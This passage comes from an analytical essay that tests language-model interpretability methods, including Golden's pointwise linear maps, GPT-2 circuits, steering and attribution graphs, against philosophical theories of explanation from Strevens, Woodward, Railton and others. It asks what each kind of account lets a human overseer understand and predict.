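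We can also compare setting a contribution to zero with leaving it open:

| Contribution | Margin if we set it to zero | The choice follows only if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| −0.3 | 3.3 | −3.3 |
| −2.4 | 5.4 | −5.4 |

In the last column, the other four contributions stay at their actual values. Each contribution needs some lower limit, even a very loose one. Without a limit, the fourth token's contribution could be −10, and the choice would no longer follow. Setting a contribution to zero reverses the choice only for the first token, so an experimenter who tested the tokens this way might still conclude that the other four made no difference.

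Ablation therefore differs from kairetic removal, because it tests only one replacement value. Removing a factor in Strevens's sense requires considering every value it could have taken. Sometimes a fact about the weights makes this easy. If the weights guaranteed that the fourth token's contribution could never fall below −0.5 in any text, researchers could derive the choice without knowing that contribution's value on this prompt.

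Explaining why the model chose "most" from its whole vocabulary requires more than explaining why it chose "most" over "only", because the logit of "most" has to be higher than those of about 128,000 other tokens. A single statement could cover most of them, such as "The logit of 'most' is at least 11, and only three other tokens have logits above 10."

The procedure also doesn't give a unique answer. "The first two contributions add up to at least 3, and the others to at least −2.9" is another true statement that entails the choice. It treats the second token as one of the main contributors, while the earlier statement grouped it with the others. An overseer who reads only one of these statements could be misled about which tokens mattered, even though both are true.

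### Are a few singular vectors enough?

Golden shortens the map differently, by keeping only the components of each matrix with the largest singular values. According to Golden, the matrices have low rank, so a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. This resembles a kairetic reduction in that it discards most of the detail, but a large singular value doesn't guarantee a large effect on the choice of word.

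A matrix with two nonzero singular values, 10 and 1, has a stable rank of 1.01, the average Golden measured for first tokens in Qwen 3 4B. If the token's embedding contains 0.05 of the first input direction and 0.9 of the second, the steps add vectors of length 0.5 and 0.9 to the output, so the step with the smaller singular value contributes more. The step with the larger one might also raise "most" and "only" equally, which would not affect the margin.

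Dropping the weaker steps also sets them to zero instead of leaving them open. To get a proper reduction, we need a limit on how much they could matter. Let *M* be the margin that the kept steps produce, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> the largest singular value that we discard for token *i*. The choice of "most" over "only" follows if

*M* > |**w**| Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>|**x**<sub>*i*</sub>|

The right side is the largest amount the discarded steps could subtract from the margin if they all worked against "most". Suppose there are eight tokens, **w** and every embedding have length 1, and *M* is 2. If every *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.2, the discarded steps could subtract at most 1.6, so the choice follows from the kept steps. If every *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0.3, they could subtract 2.4, so the choice no longer follows. The network might still choose "most", but the kept steps would not be enough to explain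 why.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether the chosen word usually survives this kind of truncation. The lists of decoded words don't show whether it does, because a word can top the list for one direction and still lose when all directions and tokens are added together. A simple test would be to keep a few steps per token, recompute the ranking, and record how many steps are needed to keep the original word on top. The test should include cases where the top words have similar scores, because truncation is most likely to change the result there.

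A truncated map could pass this test without being enlightening. The introduction to *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024) points out that we can always make a description coarser by dropping decimal places, and learn nothing. We learn more from the statement about the five contributions than from rounding, because it includes how far the numbers could move without changing the outcome.

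### Do the contributions describe causes?

The steps of the deduction must also match steps in the causal process. Strevens adds this condition to exclude a trick like the one Eberle, Kaplan and Montague used against Hempel and Oppenheim. Suppose a servant sneezed before a vizier poisoned a sultan's wine. We can deduce the poisoning from two true premises, "The servant sneezed" and "Either the servant did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine." The deduction needs both premises, so the sneeze looks like a difference-maker. Strevens rejects it because no physical process corresponds to the step from these premises to the poisoning.

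Token contributions have a milder form of this problem. The network mixes information from different tokens in every layer and never computes a separate total for each token. A contribution of 4.0 follows correctly from the frozen map, but that number may not appear anywhere in the network.

The unit that multiplies 2 by 3 illustrates this. Suppose we want to explain why its output is greater than 4. Golden's choice of what to freeze gives the row (0, 2), so *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> contributes 6. But in the actual multiplication, fixing *x*<sub>2</sub> alone doesn't guarantee an output greater than 4, because *x*<sub>1</sub> could be 0. A correct reduction is "*x*<sub>1</sub> is at least 1.5 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is at least 2.7", which guarantees an output of at least 4.05. Both factors made a difference, although the frozen map attributes the output only to *x*<sub>2</sub>.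 Similarly, a word in a prompt could matter mainly because it directs the model's attention to another word, yet have only a small contribution in the decomposition.

The full trace of the network's computation on the input is a better starting point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, and it is available for every network. They consider it usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But it is true, detailed and in causal order, as the kairetic procedure requires of a starting model.

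This approach also helps with GPT-2's backup name movers, which can mislead researchers who rely on ablation. Strevens describes a similar case in which a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while his grandmother stands ready to throw another if he fails. The prince's throw counts as a cause, even though the jar would have broken without it, because it belongs to a set of true conditions that entails the breaking and would not entail it without the throw. The grandmother's ball hitting the jar can't take the throw's place in that set because it never happened. Similarly, the main name movers count as difference-makers when they produce the answer, even though others could have replaced them.

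Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, doubts that the account can exclude the backups. Hall describes five simple "neurons". When C fires, it makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A also fires, and would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. We would say that E fired because of C, not A. Yet we can deduce that E fired without knowing whether C did, given that A fired, how the neurons are wired, what rules they follow, and that nothing outside interfered. If C fired, E fired through D, and if C did not fire, E fired through B. The deduction fails without the premise that A fired, so A looks like a difference-maker.

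Strevens could reply that A had no causal influence on E. Hall therefore supposes that A affects the colour in which E fires, but not whether it fires. Hall finds nothing in Strevens's definitions that clearly excludes A. By the same reasoning, an idle backup head could count as part of the explanation of GPT-2's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry using the example of two people throwing rocks at a bottle. The solution it describes assumes that the two throws are too dissimilar to belong to one cohesive set.

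### Where should the abstraction stop?

The network that computes |*x*| shows why Strevens needs cohesion. Suppose the input is 3 and we want to explain why the output is greater than 1. The statement "the input is greater than 1" entails this outcome. "The input is greater than 1 or less than −1" also entails it and is more general, but it combines two separate ranges of inputs, and a different unit is active in each. We should use the first statement because it is cohesive.

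Strevens calls a model cohesive if the fully detailed cases that would make it true form a contiguous set in a space of causal similarity, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' article on *Depth*. To test this, we would trace the physical states each case passes through and check that there are no gaps between the resulting paths.

This works for outputs greater than 1, but not for explaining why the output is at least 0. Every input gives an output of at least 0, and the positive and negative inputs meet at zero, so there is no gap between them even though different units produce the output on each side. The example with five tokens has a similar problem. "The contributions add up to more than zero" only restates, in terms of contributions, that "most" scored higher than "only". Yet it entails the choice of "most", it is more general than any of the other reductions, and the sets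 of five numbers that make it true have no gap between them. If we measure cohesion by these numbers, it doesn't stop us from abstracting until the explanation is empty.

In a related objection, Hall describes a window that breaks because Suzy threw a rock at it. A slightly different launch could have sent the rock past the window so fast that a sonic boom broke the glass. Since similar launches can start very different processes, cohesion has to compare whole processes. Strevens suggests that fundamental physics may determine which processes are similar. Hall calls this suggestion "hopelessly optimistic" and proposes instead to use whatever classification of processes best organises our causal knowledge.

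Hall's proposal suits neural networks better. If one copy of Llama runs on an Nvidia chip and another runs on a different make of chip, the physical processes may differ greatly, but we would want the same explanation of why both chose "most". Classifying the processes by attention heads, neurons or features would let us give the same explanation. Prompts also consist of separate words, so there is always a gap between one prompt and the next. We need some measure of similarity before we can count two prompts as cases of the same process.

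Other philosophers disagree about whether to repair cohesion or give it less weight. *Cohesive proportionality* (2024) defends it as the best way to exclude "either–or" causes, and bases it on the similarity between properties. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, argues that Strevens gives little support for requiring cohesion at the level of fundamental physics. The Lotka–Volterra equations, for example, describe how the numbers of predators and prey change together, regardless of how the predators catch their prey. Strevens accepts such explanations only within a framework, a background we take as given (here, that one population preys on the other), and ranks them below explanations that need no framework. Potochnik sees no sign that scientists try to replace them.

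A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the more basic objection that Strevens requires a good kairetic explanation to balance generality, cohesion and accuracy without fully explaining how to measure them or trade one off against another. The account might even defeat itself, because its own standards could favour Woodward's theory of explanation, which is arguably more general and only slightly less accurate as a description of how scientists explain things.

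The missing measures are a practical problem for an overseer, because two engineers could start with the same trace, reach different lists of difference-makers, and have no agreed way to decide between them.

### Do circuits do better?

Cohesion alone doesn't favour circuits when we want to explain one output, because Golden's map covers only one case and so can't combine unrelated ones. This changes when we want to explain a habit. A list of thousands of exact maps ("If the input is the first prompt, use this matrix; if it is the second, use that one") would entail every output, but it would be one enormous "either–or" statement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, whereas this list would grow with every prompt.

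According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Strevens moves from explaining one event to explaining a regularity by removing the conditions specific to that event. The remaining causal mechanism explains the regularity and all its instances. If we do this to Golden's account, we have to remove the matrix itself, which leaves only the network's weights and Golden's recipe. But if we remove Sara and Courtney from the account of GPT-2's circuit, we still have the heads and what they do with any two names.

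A circuit may still not be cohesive. If researchers merge the different routes that ACC++ found in GPT-2 into one diagram, the account becomes more general, but it may combine processes that don't belong together.

Circuits also leave out factors that sometimes decide the answer. Scientists often leave factors out deliberately. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assumes that molecules never collide. Strevens defends such idealisations because collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. The false assumption also helps to communicate that collisions don't matter.

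We can defend mean ablation in the same way. It falsely assumes that the heads outside the circuit had their average outputs, which is harmless when those heads changed the margin between the names but not which one scored higher. But when GPT-2 named the wrong person as the one who got the bone, those heads often determined the answer, and in those cases the circuit can't explain the mistake.

The circuit isn't quite enough to explain the correct answers either. The explanation of the broken jar had to include the condition that nothing interfered with the ball. An explanation of why GPT-2 chose "Sara" likewise needs a condition such as "The heads outside the circuit did not lower the margin by more than 2." A list of heads and connections doesn't include this condition. An overseer who knew it would know to monitor the omitted heads, because the condition fails when they cause a mistake.

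Strevens allows an explanation to leave out a small difference-maker in exchange for greater generality. For example, an explanation of Mars's orbit can leave out the pull of the other planets. Strevens writes that the omitted factors "literally make no contribution to our understanding" of the orbit. Potochnik objects that this depends on what we are asking. If we ask why Mars has its exact orbit, given the sun's pull, the answer is the pull of the other planets.

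We can likewise ask why GPT-2 chose the wrong name, given the circuit that normally finds the right one. The circuit is then the background, and the heads that read "bone" are part of the explanation. We couldn't justify leaving them out for the sake of generality, because the explanation would then predict the opposite name, which is more than a small loss of accuracy.

### Is the complete account the real standard?

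Peter Railton, in work published around 1980, took a more favorable view of long explanations. He described an ideal explanatory text, which would include everything causally relevant to an event and the laws that connect it all. Nobody ever writes out the whole text, but an ordinary explanation works to the extent that it gives us information about it. On this view, Putnam's geometry is a short and very useful piece of information about what a complete account would contain, and is compatible with the physicist's list of particles.

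This gives defenders of exact decompositions a good reply to the complaint about length. If the complete account is the standard, 75 million numbers are not a defect, and a circuit explains only because it conveys part of that account. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends explanations that match the steps of an algorithm to a network's internal states, also offers some support for narrow explanations. It says it is hard to see what more anyone could demand for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

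But Golden's map leaves out why the gates and attention values were what they were, so it falls short of the ideal text. The full trace of the run comes closer, but a complete text would also cover the training. If ChatGPT mentioned a goblin, for example, the complete text would include the reward signal that favoured creature words, which isn't part of the computation for a single answer.

Even with the complete text, we would need a way to decide which parts to read. The text for the broken jar includes the bystander's gravitational pull. A true statement about that pull gives us information about the text but doesn't help anyone understand why the jar broke. Railton's view therefore needs a standard of relevance, which Strevens tries to provide. Strevens's procedure must start from a detailed and true model. A historian explaining a war has no such model, but anyone with a network's weights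 can produce one for any output.

That doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. In a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, Strevens calls a system's behaviour semi-detached if we can predict it accurately from high-level properties that make a difference to it. Ecologists, for example, can often predict the size of a rabbit population from birth and death rates, without following individual rabbits. Strevens argues that there are reasons to expect semi-detachment to be very rare, and that we need to explain why it is so common. A language model's choice of word may not be semi-detached. It could depend on thousands of small contributions with no simpler pattern behind them.

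How much detail we can drop also depends on the margin. In the example with five tokens, the margin was 3.0, so we could loosen the contributions by almost 3 in total. If the last contribution had been −5.3 instead of −2.4, the margin would have been 0.1, and we could have loosened them by less than 0.1. The model would still have chosen "most", but explaining why would have required nearly exact values. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are this close, so the outputs that an overseer most needs to understand may be the ones with the longest explanations.

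## Does the decomposition say what would have happened otherwise?

An overseer who knows which factors made a difference to an output may still not know what the output would have been if they had been different. In James Woodward's view, an explanation has to include what would have happened otherwise. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to both causation and explanation.

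Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give explanations a standard form. We state the values of some variables and a generalisation that connects them to the outcome, and the outcome follows. One of their examples is the height of a plant:

height = *a*<sub>1</sub> × water + *a*<sub>2</sub> × fertiliser + *U*

*U* stands for unknown sources of error. The equation helps to explain the plant's height if it correctly predicts roughly how much taller the plant would have grown with more water, even though it is far from being a law of nature.

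An intervention is a change to the water or fertiliser that affects the height only through those variables. Watering the plant with a hose that damages the stem doesn't count, because the damage also affects the height. To explain anything, the equation must stay correct under at least some interventions that would change the outcome. An equation that stays correct under a wider range of changes gives a deeper explanation.

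Galileo's law, for example, relates the height of a fall to the time it takes. It fails on Mars, and for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they still hold when these change. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation may be to turn a background condition of the old generalisation into a variable.

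The depth of an explanation depends on the range of changes to the explained system under which its generalisation holds, not on how many other systems the generalisation covers. A generalisation about a nerve circuit found in one species of snail can hold under exactly the same interventions as one about a circuit that snails share with humans. Golden's recipe works on many families of models and the circuit in GPT-2 small describes only one, but that difference doesn't make the recipe's explanations deeper or the circuit shallow.

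### A formula that is right only at scattered points

Hitchcock and Woodward also describe a generalisation that survives some changes and still explains nothing. Near the ground, Galileo's law is *h* = 4.9*t*<sup>2</sup>, in metres and seconds. We can spoil it by adding a product that is zero at a few chosen heights, such as 5, 10 and 20 metres:

*h* + (*h* − 5)(*h* − 10)(*h* − 20) = 4.9*t*<sup>2</sup>

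The formula gives the correct time at those three heights. At 12 metres, the left side is −100, so no time satisfies the formula. Hitchcock and Woodward compare such a formula to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. They suggest excluding such formulas by requiring a generalisation to hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

A single Swish unit shows that Golden's map doesn't meet this requirement. At *x* = 1, the unit's sigmoid is 0.731, so the frozen unit computes 0.731*x*, but the true derivative at that point is 0.928.

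| Input | True output | Frozen map | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1.66 |

To see why the frozen slope is too low, write the unit as *A*(*x*)*x* and differentiate it with the product rule:

d/d*x* [*A*(*x*)*x*] = *A*(*x*) + *A*′(*x*)*x*

At *x* = 1, this is 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928. The first term is the effect of changing the input while the multiplier stays the same, and the second is the effect of the input on the multiplier. Freezing *A* makes its derivative zero, so the second term disappears. The same happens with attention values and normalisation divisors.

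Making the change smaller barely reduces the frozen map's percentage error. The map underestimates the rise in the output by 22% when *x* rises from 1 to 1.1, and by 21% when *x* rises only to 1.01. The tangent's error shrinks from 1.5% to 0.2%.

The frozen map can even get the direction of a change wrong. At *x* = −2, the frozen multiplier is 0.119, but the true derivative is −0.091. If *x* rises to −1.9, the real output falls from −0.238 to −0.247, while the frozen map's output rises to −0.226.

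The frozen map for *x* = 1 is correct at only two inputs, 1 and 0. It is correct at 0 because any multiple of zero is zero, whereas the tangent is wrong there.

### The question that a frozen map does answer

A defender could point out that the frozen map correctly answers a different question, which is what the output would be if the input changed but the multiplier didn't. If the input had been 2 and the multiplier had stayed at 0.731, the output would have been 1.46, as the map predicts. Someone could test this by overriding the multiplier in software, and Ameisen and colleagues did something similar when they kept attention fixed while changing features.

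So the frozen map does support some counterfactuals, but they are about a network whose gates, attention values and divisors stay fixed when the input changes. In the real network, editing a prompt usually changes all of them. Galileo's law can treat the earth's mass as a background condition because dropping a stone from a different height doesn't change that mass. Golden's background conditions, however, depend on the input that the overseer wants to vary. Newton improved on Galileo's law by turning constants into variables, and freezing these conditions does the reverse.

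### How far a piecewise linear formula reaches

In a ReLU network, the second term of the derivative is zero except where a unit switches. Those points form the boundaries of the region, so freezing introduces no error inside it.

The distance to the nearest boundary tells us how far the formula is guaranteed to reach in every direction. Within the region, unit *i* receives **v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x** + *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, so this distance is

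*r* = the smallest value of |**v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x** + *a*<sub>*i*</sub>| / |**v**<sub>*i*</sub>| over all hidden units

The network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1) equals 2*x* − 1 whenever *x* is at least 1. At *x* = 3, the nearest switch is 2 away, so the formula still holds if *x* changes by up to 2 in either direction. At *x* = 1.1, the nearest switch is only 0.1 away. If *x* drops to 0.9, the formula gives 0.8 but the network outputs 0.9. The same formula is therefore safer for predicting the effect of small changes at *x* = 3 than at *x* = 1.1.

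Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that extends forever, and never leaves it. They also proved that, under a mild condition, the network's confidence in one class then almost always approaches 100%. For example, if the scores of two classes in that region are 2α and α, where α is the multiplier, the network is 99.995% confident at α = 10, even if the input looks nothing like its training data.

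An overseer could use this formula to predict the overconfidence without testing any such input. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because their pixel values are limited, but it shows that we can learn a lot from a formula about untested inputs.

### Are other prompts the only neighbours that matter?

Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian "will be extremely different" a short distance from the input, but adds that this matters less for language models. Their inputs are always sequences of tokens, so there is no obvious need to study embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

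This reply has some merit. If stones could fall only from 5, 10 or 20 metres, the spoiled version of Galileo's law would be correct for every possible fall. Likewise, an account of a language model doesn't have to be accurate for inputs that lie between the embeddings of real tokens.

But it does have to be right about other real prompts, because overseers ask about those. An overseer might ask whether Llama would still have chosen "most" if the sentence had mentioned Oakland instead of Marin, or whether a model that screens job applications would have rejected the same application under a different name. The original map generally fails on these new prompts because it keeps the gates, attention values and divisors from the prompt it was made for. Each of Golden's maps covers a single prompt, which is even less than the spoiled law, which was right about three heights.

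Computing a new map for every prompt of interest would be slow. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so roughly a million prompts differ from a given eight-token prompt by one token. At 10 seconds per map, mapping them all would take almost four months. Each map also requires running the model on the new prompt first, which already shows what the model would have done.

Comparing the two maps could be useful because it would show which tokens' contributions had changed. But part of that change would come from the matrices themselves, which neither map explains.

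### Is the deepest account the longest one?

We can use a circuit to answer some questions that we can't answer with a pointwise map. If we replace "Sara" with "Emma" in a prompt about Sara and Courtney, the circuit in GPT-2 and the full model both usually give "Emma". The circuit makes some mistakes, but Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, counts a generalisation as invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes, even if it has exceptions.

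However, the circuit leaves out the heads that read the object in the sentence, so its range has a gap. Zhang and colleagues' extended circuit includes those heads, which makes it deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, though it is slightly less accurate on GPT-2's correct answers. Hitchcock and Woodward expect such conflicts between depth and accuracy. For instance, a deep theory of plant growth might predict height less accurately than the simple equation for water and fertiliser.

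By this measure, however, the full list of weights is deeper than any circuit, because it gives the right answer for every prompt and every change to the network's parts. This is a known difficulty. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, says that the 2003 version of Woodward's theory seems unable to show that high-level explanations are ever better than detailed physical ones. Imbert (2013) argues that making an explanation deeper in Woodward's sense may require including irrelevant facts. Imbert considers helping us control things a virtue of an explanation, but not an essential one.

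Given these objections, someone who prefers a circuit to the full list of weights needs a reason other than depth, such as relevance or ease of use. The pointwise map still does badly on depth, despite its length.

### Steering with a matrix from another phrase

Golden did apply a map to prompts other than its own, in the steering trial that made Qwen 3 8B describe a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices for "The Golden Gate", computed up to a middle layer, multiplied the new prompt's embeddings, and Golden mixed the result with that layer's ordinary activation:

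steered activation = λ × (ordinary activation) + (1 − λ) × **J**<sup>+</sup>(**x**<sub>steer</sub>) **x**<sub>new</sub>

The number λ sets how much of the ordinary activation remains. The rest of the model ran as usual.

Golden also tried this on two other models. Llama 3.1 8B normally continued "I'm going to arizona to see the" with a remark about the Grand Canyon. With steering, the continuation still described a trip to the Grand Canyon, but included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge", with a guess that this was the name of a trail. Gemma 3 12B normally wrote about a memorial and museum in New York, but with steering it wrote about going to see a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

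Golden takes the results as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. The results show that the matrices carry something about the bridge that the rest of the model can use. But the published results cover one prompt for each of three models, with no success rate or comparison with other steering methods. If one singular direction dominates the matrices, the matrices add nearly the same direction to the activation whatever the new prompt is. Adding a fixed vector to the activation, as in ordinary steering, might then work equally well.

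The trial also doesn't show that a map explains what happens on a second prompt. Steering works only because the matrices are wrong for that prompt. If the matrices for "The Golden Gate" had correctly described how Qwen processes the sentence about the painting, multiplying them by the sentence's embeddings would have given the ordinary activation, and mixing that activation with itself would have changed nothing.

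### Which claims can the evidence support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a ladder of causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to grade interpretability research. They illustrate its three rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Associational.** Activations in some layer correlate with refusal. This shows that we can read off from the layer whether the model will refuse, but not that the layer computes the refusal.
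2. **Interventional.** Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect under the conditions tested. It does not show that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply when it should refuse.
3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse. This is a claim about that run and doesn't automatically extend to others.

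Evidence from a lower rung can't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The figure depends on how they interpreted words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

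Joshi and colleagues grade feature labels and circuits themselves. The other rows in this table apply the same definitions to methods that work from a network's own equations, and to Golden's trial:

| Method | Rung | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise map | Counterfactual, for the frozen network only | What this output would be if the input changed and the frozen terms did not |
| Ordinary Jacobian | Counterfactual, for very small changes | How this output would respond to a slight change in the embeddings |
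| Region formula | Counterfactual, within the region | The output for any input that leaves every unit in the same state |
| Feature labels | Associational | Which texts tend to activate a feature |
| Circuit found by ablation | Interventional | How removing parts changes behaviour on the prompts tested |
| Steering trial | Interventional | That adding the matrices' output changed three continuations |

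A high rung doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The ordinary Jacobian is on the third rung, but it only describes the effects of slight changes to the input, and replacing a word is a larger change. An overseer may learn more about how the model handles a whole type of prompt from an ablated circuit, even though that is on the second rung.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that successful steering shows only that researchers can use a direction to control behaviour, not that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. The evidence would be stronger if the direction also worked on other kinds of text and affected only the intended concept.

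Counterfactual claims are in one way easier to test in networks than in medicine. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't return a patient to the same starting point and try another drug. The researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed. If we remove one attention head, we can freeze the later heads' attention values or let those heads compute new ones. The two experiments can give different results, and only the second shows what the unfrozen model would have done.

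### Testing an exact sum against the original model

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested in *DifFRACT* whether exact accounts predict the results of such experiments. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns text into images by removing noise in four steps. Their method adapts circuit tracing, including its error terms and frozen attention, so the contributions to a chosen feature again add up exactly, apart from a constant. In practice, they drop very small contributions, which typically leaves a gap of about 4 to 6%.

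They built 86 such graphs and took the 30 features in each with the most influence on other features. They switched these off one at a time in the original model, where attention could change in response, and measured how much each of the other 29 changed, which gave 870 pairs per graph. They then compared the size of each change with the pair's influence in the graph, summed over all paths between the two features.

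| | Graphs for image features (51) | Graphs for text features (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Lowest and highest rank correlation | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.73 |
| Average linear correlation | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the graph ordered all the effects correctly, and 0 means it had no overall tendency to do so. The linear correlation is higher because a few strong influences dominate it, and the graphs predicted those well. Among weaker influences, two pairs with similar predictions could have real effects that differed tenfold or more. On two other image models, the median rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image features in the first model.

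These graphs clearly contain information about what would happen in the original model, but we can't judge how much from their exact sums. Mazur and colleagues built every graph to satisfy the same equation, and some still predicted the experiments much better than others. One possible reason for the errors is that the graphs hold attention fixed. Another is that the total strength of the paths is only a rough measure of how large an effect should be. The comparison used absolute sizes, so it didn't test whether the graphs predicted increases and decreases correctly. The 86 features came from the researchers' own case studies, not a random sample.

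Mazur and colleagues also tested what would have appeared in the picture otherwise. In the graph for a feature that represents cats, they found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. On prompts that asked for a dog, reversing this suppressor alone produced no cats in 36 images, which they had expected because other features still represented the dog. Weakening the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of the 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of the images. The combined experiment used weaker settings than the separate ones, so it doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

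## What can an overseer understand and do with each kind of account?

Mazur and colleagues used software to check their graphs against experiments. But an overseer who wants to use such a graph has to work out what it implies, or at least judge whether someone else has done so correctly. That takes understanding, which depends on the reader as well as the account, so an engineer and a judge can read the same correct account of a network while only one of them understands it.

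Strevens argued in 2013 that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Much then depends on what "grasp" means. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez borrows an example from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, in which a student says that global warming happens because atmospheric CO₂ is rising. The answer is correct, but the student may have memorised it. To understand the warming, the student must also be able to reason with a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

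De Regt therefore treats understanding as a skill. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of fast-moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski similarly propose testing understanding by whether a person can correctly say what would have happened if things had been different.

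Golden's map does badly on both tests. Nobody can look at its 75 million numbers and see roughly what follows from them. But someone who understands GPT-2's circuit for Sara and Courtney can usually predict the model's answer for other names without arithmetic.

One map covers only one sentence, however skilled its reader. A defender could still reply that skills improve with practice. De Regt thinks standards of intelligibility change over time. In the seventeenth century, scientists found a force intelligible only if bodies touched, but after Newton's success they accepted gravity acting at a distance. Engineers who work with singular vectors every day might likewise learn to see things in them that other people can't.

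### Can a false account give understanding?

Accounts based on circuits and features are short enough to grasp, but they aren't strictly true. Some philosophers think a false account can still give understanding. Catherine Elgin, for example, calls the useful idealisations in science "felicitous falsehoods".

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) takes an example from Potochnik. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has found no blood often gets some from another bat. Biologists explain this with a model of a repeated game, in which bats that share with others who share do better in the long run. The model falsely assumes that bats always interact in pairs, reproduce asexually and have an infinite population. Potochnik argues that these assumptions are necessary because they isolate one causal pattern (sharing benefits a bat if others share in return)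 from everything else that affects bats.

Páez applies the idea to surrogate models, which are simple models that approximate a complicated one. One example is a short list of if–then rules for estimating a patient's risk of stroke, about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use. A doctor can follow the rules to see how the estimate would change if the patient had a different history. Páez thinks a surrogate only has to be, in Elgin's phrase, "true enough" of the original.

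The right test also depends on who needs to understand the model. Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. An account that satisfies the model's developers may therefore be useless to the people who act on the model's outputs.

Páez also makes a stronger claim, that true explanations of a deep network's outputs are out of reach, partly because nobody can verify the parameters in the hidden layers when many different settings would predict equally well. This reason doesn't apply to a model whose weights are available. Other settings might have fitted the training data, but anyone with the weights can read which one the model uses. For such models, true accounts are easy to get but so long that they are hard to use.

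### Is a simplified account only a rationalisation?

Critics suspect that explanations based on simplified models of neural networks resemble rationalizations, in which people decide for one reason and then offer a more respectable one. Boris Babic and colleagues call the benefits of such models "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher states the objection, a simplified model probably doesn't provide much understanding because it computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different answers.

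Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that the second defect is unavoidable, because if an explanation matched the model perfectly, we could use the explanation and throw the model away. Golden's map is a partial exception. It matches the model perfectly at one input, but we still need the model to compute the map and to process every other sentence. Rudin's argument works only for accounts meant to cover all inputs.

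Fleisher replies that good scientific models have both defects too. The ideal gas law represents molecules as if they did not interact, and its predictions are inaccurate under some conditions, but students who learn it understand gases better than before. Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation and not just a mistake:

- It makes the account simple enough for people to use.
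- It marks some factors as making no difference.
- It leaves out some real causal patterns so that people can concentrate on others.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, the method that Chu and colleagues found to be inexact. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In an example from LIME's developers, the linear model showed that a classifier that told wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear in the training pictures of wolves. Although the network doesn't compute a linear formula, an overseer could tell from the linear model that the classifier would fail on other sets of images.

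We can look for the same signs in the false assumption behind Golden's map, that gates and attention values would stay frozen if the input changed. This assumption makes the mathematics linear but doesn't make the result easy for people to use. Whether what it leaves out matters depends on the task. Yang and colleagues measured the influence that freezing ignores and found that it was close to zero for classifying the sentiment of sentences but substantial for translation. Freezing is therefore closer to a harmless idealisation for sentiment classification than for translation.

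Fleisher's comparison with the gas law has a weakness. Physicists know fairly well when the law fails, and they can then switch to a more accurate equation. But researchers used the circuit for Sara and Courtney for years before anyone traced the heads that read the word "bone". An overseer who knows a false account's limits can rely on it much more safely.

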